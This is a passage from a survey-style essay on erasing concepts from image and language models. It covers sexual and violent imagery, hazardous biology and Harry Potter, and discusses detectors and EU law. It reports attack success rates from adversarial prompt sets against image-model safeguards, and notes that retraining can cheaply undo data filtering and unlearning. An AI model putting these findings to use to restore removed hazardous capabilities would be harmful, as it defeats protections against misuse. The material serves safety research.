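Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, try to separate the target from whatever appears alongside it. They work with CLIP as a classifier, not with an image generator. A language model that can read images lists the things it sees in the forget set, and CLIP's text encoder turns each item on the list into a vector. These vectors are the columns of a dictionary $C$. The method then describes each image's activation $z$ as a combination of a few of them:

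$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term pushes most of the weights $w$ to zero, so a picture of a turtle on a beach might be represented as a weighted combination of just turtle, sand and water. Fine-tuning then suppresses the turtle component and preserves the others.

Lin and colleagues prove that if the removed part has total weight $t$, the score for the target falls by at least $\alpha t$ and the score for any other concept changes by at most $\eta t$. $\alpha$ is a minimum similarity between the removed vectors and the target, and $\eta$ is a maximum similarity between them and the other concept. Removal is selective if $\alpha$ is much larger than $\eta$. But $\eta$ may not be small for horses and donkeys, and they acknowledge that selective removal is harder when concepts overlap heavily.

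Lin and colleagues nevertheless report good results. After the method removed box turtles from one version of CLIP, accuracy on them fell from 68.0% to 1.2%, while accuracy on three related classes rose from 48.7% to 50.7%. After it removed red foxes, accuracy on them fell from 48.0% to zero, while accuracy on the related classes rose from 38.7% to 50.0%. The related classes are siblings of the target, not members of it, so the test avoids the problem with mares. Part of the rise may be an artefact, since a classifier that no longer outputs "red fox" can't mistake other animals for red foxes. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether someone could recover the erased class by retraining the model. They expect difficulty with abstract or relational targets that are hard to describe in words.

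### Specifying the result

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, start from the pictures an edited model should produce. Let $p(x\mid y)$ be the probability that the original model draws picture $x$ for prompt $y$, and let $E(x)$ measure how strongly the picture shows the target. Of all the distributions that keep the average of $E$ below a chosen limit, the one closest to the original has the form

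$$p^*(x\mid y)\propto p(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Pictures with $E=0$ keep their odds relative to one another. Suppose a donkey prompt produces a donkey alone 90% of the time and a donkey with a horse 10% of the time, and the exponential is 0.01 for pictures with horses. The donkey alone then has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.001), or 99.9%. Horses almost disappear and no ordinary picture of a donkey becomes less likely, however much the activations overlap. The ideal result therefore exists for any two concepts that a detector can tell apart. The difficulty is reaching it by changing weights that both concepts use.

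The result also depends on the detector. TILDE uses CLIP to measure how similar a picture is to the target's name, and sets $E$ to zero when the similarity is below a threshold. This threshold is a boundary someone has drawn around the concept, much like a cut-off for similarity to a prototype. When George and colleagues removed it while erasing Pikachu, the model drew only 8% of the related characters correctly, compared with 76% when the threshold was in place. Even with the threshold, erasing "horse" would still harm the model's drawings of donkeys that CLIP scores as too similar to "horse".

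On four objects (apple, banana, golf ball and cat), TILDE removed the target from 97% of pictures, and the model drew related concepts correctly 72% of the time. The original model's overall accuracy was 89%. An older method, DUO, kept slightly more related concepts (76%) but removed the target less often (91%). For cat, TILDE removed the target from 96% of pictures and kept 82% of related concepts. For dog, the figures were 94% and 59%. George and colleagues attribute the weaker results on objects to closer links between neighbouring concepts, which fits the idea of overlap.

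George and colleagues took some care to distinguish a concept's members from its neighbours. TILDE can also train on related concepts that the model should keep, and the instructions for listing them exclude synonyms, subtypes and parts of the target. Training on them raised the share of related characters kept from 76% to 84% when the target was Pikachu. For the test, however, they asked a language model for "semantically entangled" concepts, a description that would also fit a labrador when the target is "dog". Their removal tests used prompts that name the target, so the results don't measure how often a horse would still appear for "a jockey at the racetrack".

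## Sexual and violent images: one concept with several centres

Horses look much alike, so an erasure method can target roughly one region of the activations. Violent pictures vary more. A stabbing, a gunfight and a riot are all violent, but the gunfight may show no blood and the stabbing may show no crowd. In all three, people are hurting or threatening one another, but no particular shape or colour goes with that. Harmless pictures can also have the same visual features, since surgery is bloody and a football crowd can look much like a riot.

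*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that erasure methods do badly on such broad concepts because they represent the target with a single signal. In the paper's examples, the earlier methods SAFREE and TRCE mainly suppressed bloodshed and left gunfights and riots in place.

Deleting a single direction tends to work worse as a concept gets more varied. Suppose stabbings, gunfights and riots correspond to three directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The cosine between their average and each of them is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58, so deleting the direction of the average removes only a third of each one's squared length. With sixteen such directions, it would remove a sixteenth. Real directions overlap, so deleting their average should remove more than this.

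The prototype account can allow for this, since a person could store one summary for riots and another for stabbings. Cai and colleagues similarly give each concept several prototypes.

### From paired prompts to prototypes

The method starts with 400 prompts per concept, written from templates. Each has a matching prompt that leaves out the concept but keeps everything else. For example, one pair replaces "artistic nude silhouette" with "casual clothing" but keeps the dressing room, the lighting and the camera angle. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates four images for each prompt, using the same random starting noise for both prompts in a pair, so the images differ mainly in the concept.

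CLIP's image encoder turns every picture into a vector. Let $z_{ij}$ be the vector for picture $j$ from prompt $i$, and $z^-_{ik}$ the vector for picture $k$ from its twin. Cai and colleagues compute every difference

$$z_{ij}-z^-_{ik}$$

which gives 16 differences per pair of prompts and 6,400 per concept. Averaging them all would produce a single direction for the concept. Instead, k-means sorts them into 16 clusters, and the average of each cluster is a prototype.

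The denoiser takes its instructions from text, so it can't use these image vectors directly. For each prototype, Cai and colleagues optimise a short invented prompt until CLIP's text encoder gives it a vector pointing in nearly the same direction. When a user enters a prompt $c$, the system finds the most similar invented prompt, $p$. If the similarity is below a threshold, the model runs as usual. Otherwise, each denoising step also pushes the picture away from $p$:

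$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]-\beta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(p)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first two terms are ordinary guidance, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push away from the concept. The weights never change, so the method avoids the concept without erasing it from the network.

The method doesn't require a definition of violence, but someone has to write prompts with and without violent content. If the templates never mention poisoning, the method probably won't find a prototype for it.

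### Half a percentage point

Cai and colleagues tested the method on I2P, a set of 4,703 user prompts in seven harmful categories. They pooled the prototypes for all seven categories because one prompt can be harmful in several ways. The table shows how often Q16, an automatic detector of inappropriate pictures, flagged the resulting images. TRCE changes the model's weights in two stages of training.

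| Category | Unedited model | ESD | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | 16.7% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | 16.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | 16.1% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Violence | 40.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Overall | 35.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

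The prototypes have the lowest overall rate, but they lead TRCE by only half a percentage point, or about 24 pictures if each prompt produced one. TRCE did better on illegal activity and shocking pictures, and on two of three sets of prompts designed to get round safeguards. Attacks from those two sets succeeded 2.0% and 7.7% of the time against TRCE, compared with 14.5% and 13.3% against the prototypes. Attacks from the third set succeeded 6.7% of the time against both.

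The violence results weaken the argument that one signal isn't enough, because ESD, which steers away from a single prompt, did almost as well there as the prototypes. Cai and colleagues took ESD's figures from the paper that introduced TRCE, so the conditions may not match exactly. Still, using several centres seems to have helped much more with sexual pictures and illegal activity than with violence.

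Cai and colleagues also tested how the number of prototypes affects erasure, using from 1 to 128 for sexual and shocking pictures. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the detectors flagged fewer pictures, but the pictures also matched their prompts less well. With 32 or more, the match improved again and the detection rate stayed low. They recommend about 16 for broad concepts, although 32 seems at least as good from their description of the results. Two prototypes were enough for a cartoon character, and one was enough for an artist's style.

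With one prototype, the method represents the concept as a single summary, while with 6,400, each prototype would be the difference between two individual pictures, which is close to storing examples. The results support something in between, but the improvement from 1 to 16 prototypes may have another cause. With more prototypes, at least one is more likely to be similar enough to the prompt to pass the threshold, so the guidance may just have been switched on more often. A useful control would keep the 16 prototypes and the threshold but choose among the prototypes at random.

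### Football, waitresses and graffiti

To interpret the prototypes, Cai and colleagues found the words closest to each one in CLIP's space. Four of the 16 prototypes for "sexual" were close to words for nudity and three to words for lingerie and swimwear. Another was closest to "hikers" and "bearded", and they dismissed one as noise.

The prototypes for the other concepts are stranger. One for violence is close to "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff", and another to "bartender" and "waitress". Five of the 16 for illegal activity concern graffiti or paint, which Cai and colleagues attribute to internet captions that associate graffiti with vandalism. None of these similarities is above 0.23, so the words are only a rough guide to what a prototype represents. But if they are accurate, the method may steer the model away from ordinary pictures of rugby matches, bars and murals. Cai and colleagues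 measured general picture quality, which might not reveal damage to these kinds of pictures.

The model has apparently learned what tends to appear in pictures labelled violent or illegal. These features are useful evidence that a picture belongs in one of those categories, but they don't make it belong, just as grey hair doesn't make someone a grandmother. For example, a mural is illegal if the owner of the wall didn't agree to it, and a picture of the mural rarely shows whether the owner agreed.

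### Examples in families

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) divides each concept into "families" before erasing it. The four families for violence are blood and gore, weapon threats, physical combat and dramatic distress. Each family has a list of keywords, some example pictures and a harmless replacement for each keyword, such as "handshake" for "knife attack". A language model drafted the lists, and the researchers edited them lightly.

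At each denoising step, the system first checks whether the picture is heading towards violence in general, using one average of keywords such as "weapon" and "fight". Once the similarity passes a threshold, the guidance stays on. Cross-attention then shows which regions of the picture match which family, and each region goes to the family that matches best. Finally, the system pushes each region from the harmful keywords towards the replacements:

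$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\,\big(d_f^{\,\text{safe}}-d_f^{\,\text{harm}}\big)$$

Here $M_f$ is the region for family $f$, $s$ is the strength, and each $d$ is the change that the family's averaged keywords make to the denoiser's prediction. This method changes parts of the picture and pushes them toward a target, whereas Cai and colleagues' method pushes the whole picture away from something.

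The method averages the examples within each family, so despite its name it uses about four prototypes per concept and doesn't follow the exemplar account. The example pictures only help to find the right region, and the steering relies entirely on the text. One picture per family was enough for sexual content, and for hate, using eight instead of one raised the success rate only from 61.7% to 65.0%.

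Kil and colleagues also tested more directly whether several centres are better than one, by averaging all four families into a single signal and leaving the other settings unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, then judged the pictures for the 60 I2P prompts in each category that Q16 scored as most toxic. "Irrelevant" means that the picture contained nothing from the domain. For nudity, for example, it could mean that the picture showed no person.

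| | Acceptable | Full violation | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, four families | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Sexual, one average | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Violence, four families | 88.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Violence, one average | 85.0% | 1.7% | 13.3% |
| Seven categories, four families each | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Seven categories, one average each | 67.6% | 12.6% | 19.8% |

For sexual pictures, the families made no difference. For violence, the single average left one full violation and the families left three, but the single average also produced more irrelevant pictures. In the seven-category averages, the rates of full violation were nearly equal, but the single average again produced clearly more irrelevant pictures. So several centres helped here mainly by preserving more of the rest of the picture, while one centre removed the harm about as well. Kil and colleagues had tuned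 the settings for the version with families, which may exaggerate even this benefit.

Dividing the concept into families apparently matters more than listing the details of each one. When Kil and colleagues replaced each family's keyword list with the family's name, the score for violence was 91.7%, slightly higher than with the full lists. A developer may therefore need only a short list of the kinds of violence to remove, which is easier to write than a definition.

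### What the detectors count

All these percentages depend on a person or program deciding what counts as sexual or violent. NudeNet, a common detector of sexual pictures, detects body parts on a fixed list, such as exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals. A developer who tests an erasure method with it has in effect adopted a definition, even if the method needed none. That definition excludes a sex scene under a blanket but may include an illustration in a leaflet about breast cancer.

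Q16, by contrast, uses CLIP and was trained on pictures that people had rated for moral acceptability. It extends those ratings to new pictures, so the test of erasure rests on a set of examples. Q16 is also less independent of Cai and colleagues' method than it looks, because the method's prototypes come from CLIP too. If CLIP doesn't place some kind of violent picture near other violent pictures, the method and the detector may both miss it.

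Kil and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B written instructions with four labels: irrelevant, safe, partial and full. Their instructions for violence are close to the definition Longworth and Scarantino proposed for art, a long list of alternatives joined by "or". A picture is a full violation if, for example, it shows someone being stabbed, a gun aimed at a person, or a terrified victim near a weapon. Under one rule, a weapon, a person and aggressive framing are sufficient together. A holstered weapon in a lawful setting is safe. The list is usable, but the judge must still decide much of what counts as "aggressive framing".

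Kil and colleagues then scored the same pictures with NudeNet and with their own instructions. Two sets of adversarial prompts show how far the results can differ:

| Prompts | Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full nudity by the instructions | No person in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4DN | SAFREE with SGF | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% |
| P4DN | Kil and colleagues | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
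| Ring-A-Bell | Kil and colleagues | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

On P4DN, the two judges rank the methods in opposite orders. SGF's set-up already used NudeNet during generation, which may partly explain its low score on that detector. On Ring-A-Bell, nearly half of RECE's pictures contain no person, a failure that its excellent scores on both nudity measures don't reflect. Q16 scores don't reveal irrelevant pictures either. Q16 flagged only 13.3% of one method's pictures for self-harm prompts, while Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 86.7% of them irrelevant.

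The newer judge also has faults. Its instructions class "topless but wearing bottoms" as partial nudity and "fully exposed breasts" as full nudity, so some pictures fit both labels. Kil and colleagues count partial nudity as acceptable, which makes every method look better than it does under NudeNet.

Twenty volunteers also labelled pictures. When "safe" and "partial" were merged into one label, the model agreed with the majority of volunteers on 93% of pictures for sexual content, 90% for violence and 70% for harassment. Harassment may be harder to judge because it depends more on how people relate to one another and less on objects in the scene. Across all the concepts, the model found 32 of the 34 full violations that people saw, but it reported 85 in total. It is therefore better at catching violations than at measuring how many remain.

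### Consent is not in the picture

Better detectors can't solve the problem for non-consensual intimate images. Two identical pictures can show the same person naked, one made with her agreement and one without. Suppose that someone made a share $p$ of a group of indistinguishable pictures with consent. A detector that receives only the picture must give the same answer for all of them, so the share it gets wrong is at least

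$$\min(p,\,1-p)$$

If half had consent, it does no better than a coin toss. More training data wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the input.

The law deals with this by relying on facts outside the picture, such as consent. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new article requires the depicted person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

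The article is close to a classical definition. Something falls under the ban only if it meets every condition, and each condition depends on something different:

| Condition | What settles it |
|---|---|
| It shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | The picture |
| It is realistic | The picture |
| It depicts an identifiable person | The picture and a real person |
| The person did not consent to it | What that person agreed to |

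For the first condition, the European Union lists body parts much as NudeNet does, including genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A topless picture that Kil and colleagues would count as acceptable could therefore break the law if it realistically showed an identifiable woman who hadn't agreed to it. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. It also excludes pictures of people who don't exist, as AlgorithmWatch had requested in its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (2026).

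Even the rule on editing depends on how the new picture differs from the original. Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture does not count as "manipulating" it in the banned sense, but increasing the exposure of the body does. The same final picture could therefore be legal or illegal depending on which picture the person started with. Doctors may also use such systems in an emergency on a patient who cannot consent, even though the resulting picture could look the same as an illegal one.

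In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release about the vote, Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers responsible for the text, described the apps' purpose as humiliating and degrading people. The legal article doesn't require that purpose. This is probably sensible, since a picture can harm someone even if its maker thought it was flattering.

Several methods suppress most violent imagery even though violence is hard to define. Non-consensual intimate imagery has a fairly exact definition, but no edit to an image model can remove it and leave consensual imagery intact, because consent, the deciding attribute, is outside the model. A developer can only remove the model's ability to meet one of the other conditions in the definition. A model that can't draw realistic intimate parts can't produce non-consensual intimate imagery, but it can't produce anatomical illustrations or realistic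 nudes of imaginary people either. A model that can't depict identifiable people can't produce ordinary portraits.

The law doesn't require erasure. The European Union says the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability. The ban applies to systems intended to produce the banned material, and to others where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. A system intended to make intimate pictures of real people must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

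## Hazardous biology: removing the examples before training

Knowledge of how a virus spreads can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A description of the virus rarely shows which use the reader has in mind, just as a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A developer may still want a public model to know less about such subjects. If they are training the model from scratch, they can leave the relevant documents out of the training data instead of erasing the knowledge afterwards.

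On the exemplar account, removing the examples before training should be the surest way to erase a concept. Filtering out every instance directly produces the model that unlearning, as opposed to untraining, aims for, but someone first has to decide what counts as an instance of hazardous biology.

### A test built from neighbouring knowledge

Much of the research on this problem relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The public version that later researchers used has 1,273 biology questions.

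The experts who wrote WMDP's questions couldn't ask about the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing the answers would spread it. Instead, they sorted knowledge into three levels and asked about the middle one. The lowest level is ordinary biology, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The highest is instructions for making a weapon. The middle level includes expert virology, and Li and colleagues describe it as a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the real hazard. A model that loses this middle level should be less able to help someone make a weapon.

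Some evidence supports that assumption. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Their unlearning method, CUT, lowered one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would score 25%). The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But CUT also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which they had wanted to keep.

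### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried filtering instead, training several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, with extra scientific and instructional text in the last 50 billion.

Their filter started from the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's forget set for biology. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms. The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. Even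 the two-stage version added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with ordinary multiple choice and with a format I'll call fill-in. In fill-in, the model never sees the four options together, and the researchers check which one the model assigns the highest probability as an answer to the question.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
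|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, with little or no loss on general tests. The multiple-choice result is less clear, because the model filtered with the word list alone kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

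Part of the reason may be that WMDP is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, only seven points below their unfiltered model's 53%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. The multiple-choice column above excludes those 405, but the remaining questions could still contain weaker clues. The fill-in test leaves less room for such tricks, but it is also harder. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, so there was less knowledge for the test to detect.

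Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the low scores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points.

### Retraining and open books

The main advantage of filtering is that it is harder to undo than safeguards added after training. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the papers from the forget set, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best of those safeguards withstood.

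One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. It scored slightly better than filtering did on the multiple-choice test, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. The same retraining didn't change the filtered models' scores. The small logical networks showed the same contrast between editing a trained network and training a new one without the target.

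Filtering didn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made such information harder to use, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood retraining when the prompt also included the abstract.

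This weakness matters less when the information is available through a web search, because the user could find it without the model. It may even be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private, because the company could give trusted researchers a database of sensitive papers for the model to read, without training a second model. But filtering has erased only certain facts, and the model can still read about the subject and reason about what it reads.

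### Where the boundary fell

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any line between acceptable and unacceptable biology leaves grey areas, because the same knowledge has good and bad uses. "We do not confront this challenge here," they write, and take WMDP as their target. Their boundary therefore came from earlier choices. Experts chose the topics, Li and colleagues collected papers on them, and a language model turned the papers into a list of words.

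The forget set includes papers that the question writers used, so the filter and the test share a source. A low score shows that the filter removed the material the test covers. But if the question writers left out a dangerous topic, the filter could miss it and the test wouldn't reveal the mistake, which is the usual problem with a forget set. They deliberately left some topics out, because a public benchmark can't list every sensitive area.

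A filter can miss a hazardous document, most likely an atypical one, such as a plainly worded forum post with none of the technical terms. It can also remove a harmless document about a related concept, such as a paper on vaccines.

The word list seems to miss little scientific writing about the target, but the test of it shows little about the atypical documents it is most likely to miss. The list caught 98% of the target documents in a test set of papers, automatic rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles, and some web pages. But it had already flagged all of those web pages, so the test couldn't include a page that it had missed.

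The list often flagged harmless documents. Excluding web pages, only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target. Given the make-up of that test set, the list must have flagged about half of the harmless documents, many of which were ordinary biology papers. In the main training data, the list flagged 8.4% of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 0.94% with a 50% probability cut-off. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strict filter removed were harmless.

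Filtering did surprisingly little damage, probably because so much other text remained, though the tests may have missed some of the damage. O'Brien and colleagues measured benign biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP. Filtering was most likely to harm these two subjects, and CUT had damaged one of them.

The classifier's cut-off is also a choice. In the last phase of training, a cut-off of 0.5 removed 2.0% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a cut-off of about 0.01, which removed 5.0%. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is reasonable for a dangerous subject. But they were drawing a boundary for a purpose, as Wittgenstein thought anyone could, rather than discovering where hazardous biology ends.

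### Removing words instead of documents

A more precise filter could reduce both kinds of error. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to keep.

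To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model picked out about 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it, or if it is next to a medical token and at least one of them is active. The second rule lets the label cover all of "insert the catheter". No single feature is necessary, because any of about 180,000 pairs is sufficient. Longworth and Scarantino proposed defining art with a similar long list of alternatives, but here nobody had to write the list out.

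A smaller classifier then learned from these labels and labeled each token in the training data, using the words on both sides of it. Context matters because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and Rathi and Radford cite Wittgenstein on this point.

One measure of the effect is how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was less than 1/7,000 of the original amount when tokens were removed, and about 1/30 when whole documents were. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in more distant subjects. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method from Li and colleagues that is applied after training.

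The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A linear probe separated medical tokens from others almost as well in these models as in an unfiltered one. Judged by the probe, the filtered models still had the concept of medicine, although they had learned hardly any medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. In support, probes on the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Recognition is also useful because developers can train a model to refuse questions about a subject it can identify. After such training, the model with tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while refusing few other questions.

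When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped token labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's cut-off helped because it caught more medical text. It also removed more biology, but larger models could learn biology from the text that remained. Missing an atypical example of the target concept therefore seems worse than removing text about a neighbouring concept, at least when text about the neighbour is plentiful.

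Even a perfect classifier for medical text could miss some of what teaches a model medicine, because models can also learn a subject from text about something else. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford also say filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, and they suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one.

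### An exact boundary

The boundary of what to remove can be much sharper for biological models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used a database that assigns each protein to a species or group. This let them exclude proteins from all viruses, only from viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans, or only from viruses that infect humans. The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, so it relied on similarity as well as classification.

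The filters made models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially larger models, but barely changed performance on other proteins. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, increasing the model's size from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised its score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. Scores on other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way.

But "viral protein" didn't behave like a single concept. In the largest filtered model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in predicting sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viral families, the loss was mostly limited to those families. This fits the exemplar account, since the model learned each family largely from that family's own members. So if the exclusion list omitted a family, the model would probably still learn it.

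The removal was easy to reverse, even though its boundary was exact. Retraining on the excluded sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Most of the relevant protein sequences, by contrast, are already public. How long an erasure lasts may therefore depend more on who else has the examples than on how well the concept can be defined.

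The boundary is also exact only because it is drawn around viruses, not dangerous viruses specifically. Many viruses infect only bacteria, and the tests measured skill with viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm. Narrowing the filter to dangerous viruses would again require a list of them.

### Shielding the neighbours

Training from scratch is expensive, so some researchers try to protect neighbouring knowledge while editing a finished model. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts with pairs of questions from the same field, one hazardous and one harmless. The method records the activations for the harmless questions and finds a small set of directions, the columns of $V$, that capture most of them. If $\Delta W$ is a change to a layer's weights, its effect on an activation $h$ becomes

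$$\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top})\,h$$

The bracket deletes the part of $h$ that lies along the protected directions. Suppose the harmless activations all point along (1, 0) and a hazardous one is (1, 1). The edit then leaves the harmless activations unchanged and acts only on the (0, 1) part of the hazardous one. If the two questions had the same activation, the edit would change neither.

Ronchetti's motivation includes biology, such as protecting vaccine research, but the forget set and WMDP test were about computer security. On Qwen3.5-4B, one version of the method reduced the share of hazardous requests the model answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all 519 harmless counterparts. Its WMDP score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. On Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score fell further,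 from 38.4% to 28.1%, but general knowledge also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

The evidence that the shield protects useful knowledge is also limited. The score for harmless questions counts any answer, right or wrong, so a model that had forgotten the subject could still get full marks. For biology itself, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested a related method and reports that it scored lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on general knowledge.

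## Harry Potter: letting the model recognise what should go

The biology filters relied on word lists, trained classifiers or a database of species. Many concepts have nothing so explicit, but people can still recognise examples of them. Most readers could tell that a page about a boy, an owl and a letter from a school of magic belongs to Harry Potter. Yet no name or object appears on every page of the books, and other novels also have owls and schools of magic.

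Language models can often recognise such pages too. If recognition is enough for erasure, a developer could use the model's own classifications instead of a definition, much as researchers working on gender used labels.

### The novice and the expert

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, developed this idea into a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. ELM doesn't ask the model whether a text is about Harry Potter. It puts a label before the text and measures how likely the text then becomes. One label, $c_-$, describes an expert on the concept, and the other, $c_+$, describes a novice. By Bayes' rule,

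$$\frac{P(c_+\mid x)}{P(c_-\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid c_+)}{P(x\mid c_-)}\cdot\frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last factor is the same for every text $x$. Comparing the text's probability under the two labels therefore shows which label the model implicitly assigns to it. ELM applies this comparison to each possible next token $x_t$, given the text so far, $x_{<t}$:

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

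The constant $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the text so far is "Harry's two best friends are Ron and", and the model considers only three next words, with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Original | As expert | As novice | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 80% | 90% | 30% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Sarah | 10% | 5% | 35% | 42% | 49.6% |
| Tom | 10% | 5% | 35% | 42% | 49.6% |

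With $\eta=1$, "Hermione" gets 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27, and the other two names get 0.1 × 0.35/0.05 = 0.7 each. Dividing by the total, 1.67, gives the target probabilities.

ELM then trains the model to produce the target probabilities without any label. For Harry Potter, Gandikota and colleagues used 3,000 passages of up to 700 characters from the novels. They updated only a few early layers and required the change in each weight matrix to be the product of two thin matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust. When they removed that second restriction in a test on hazardous subjects, the model scored 45.2% instead of 56.6% on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions.

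ELM therefore needs no definition of Harry Potter, but someone still has to choose the passages. The model determines only which words in those passages become less likely.

### Three goals

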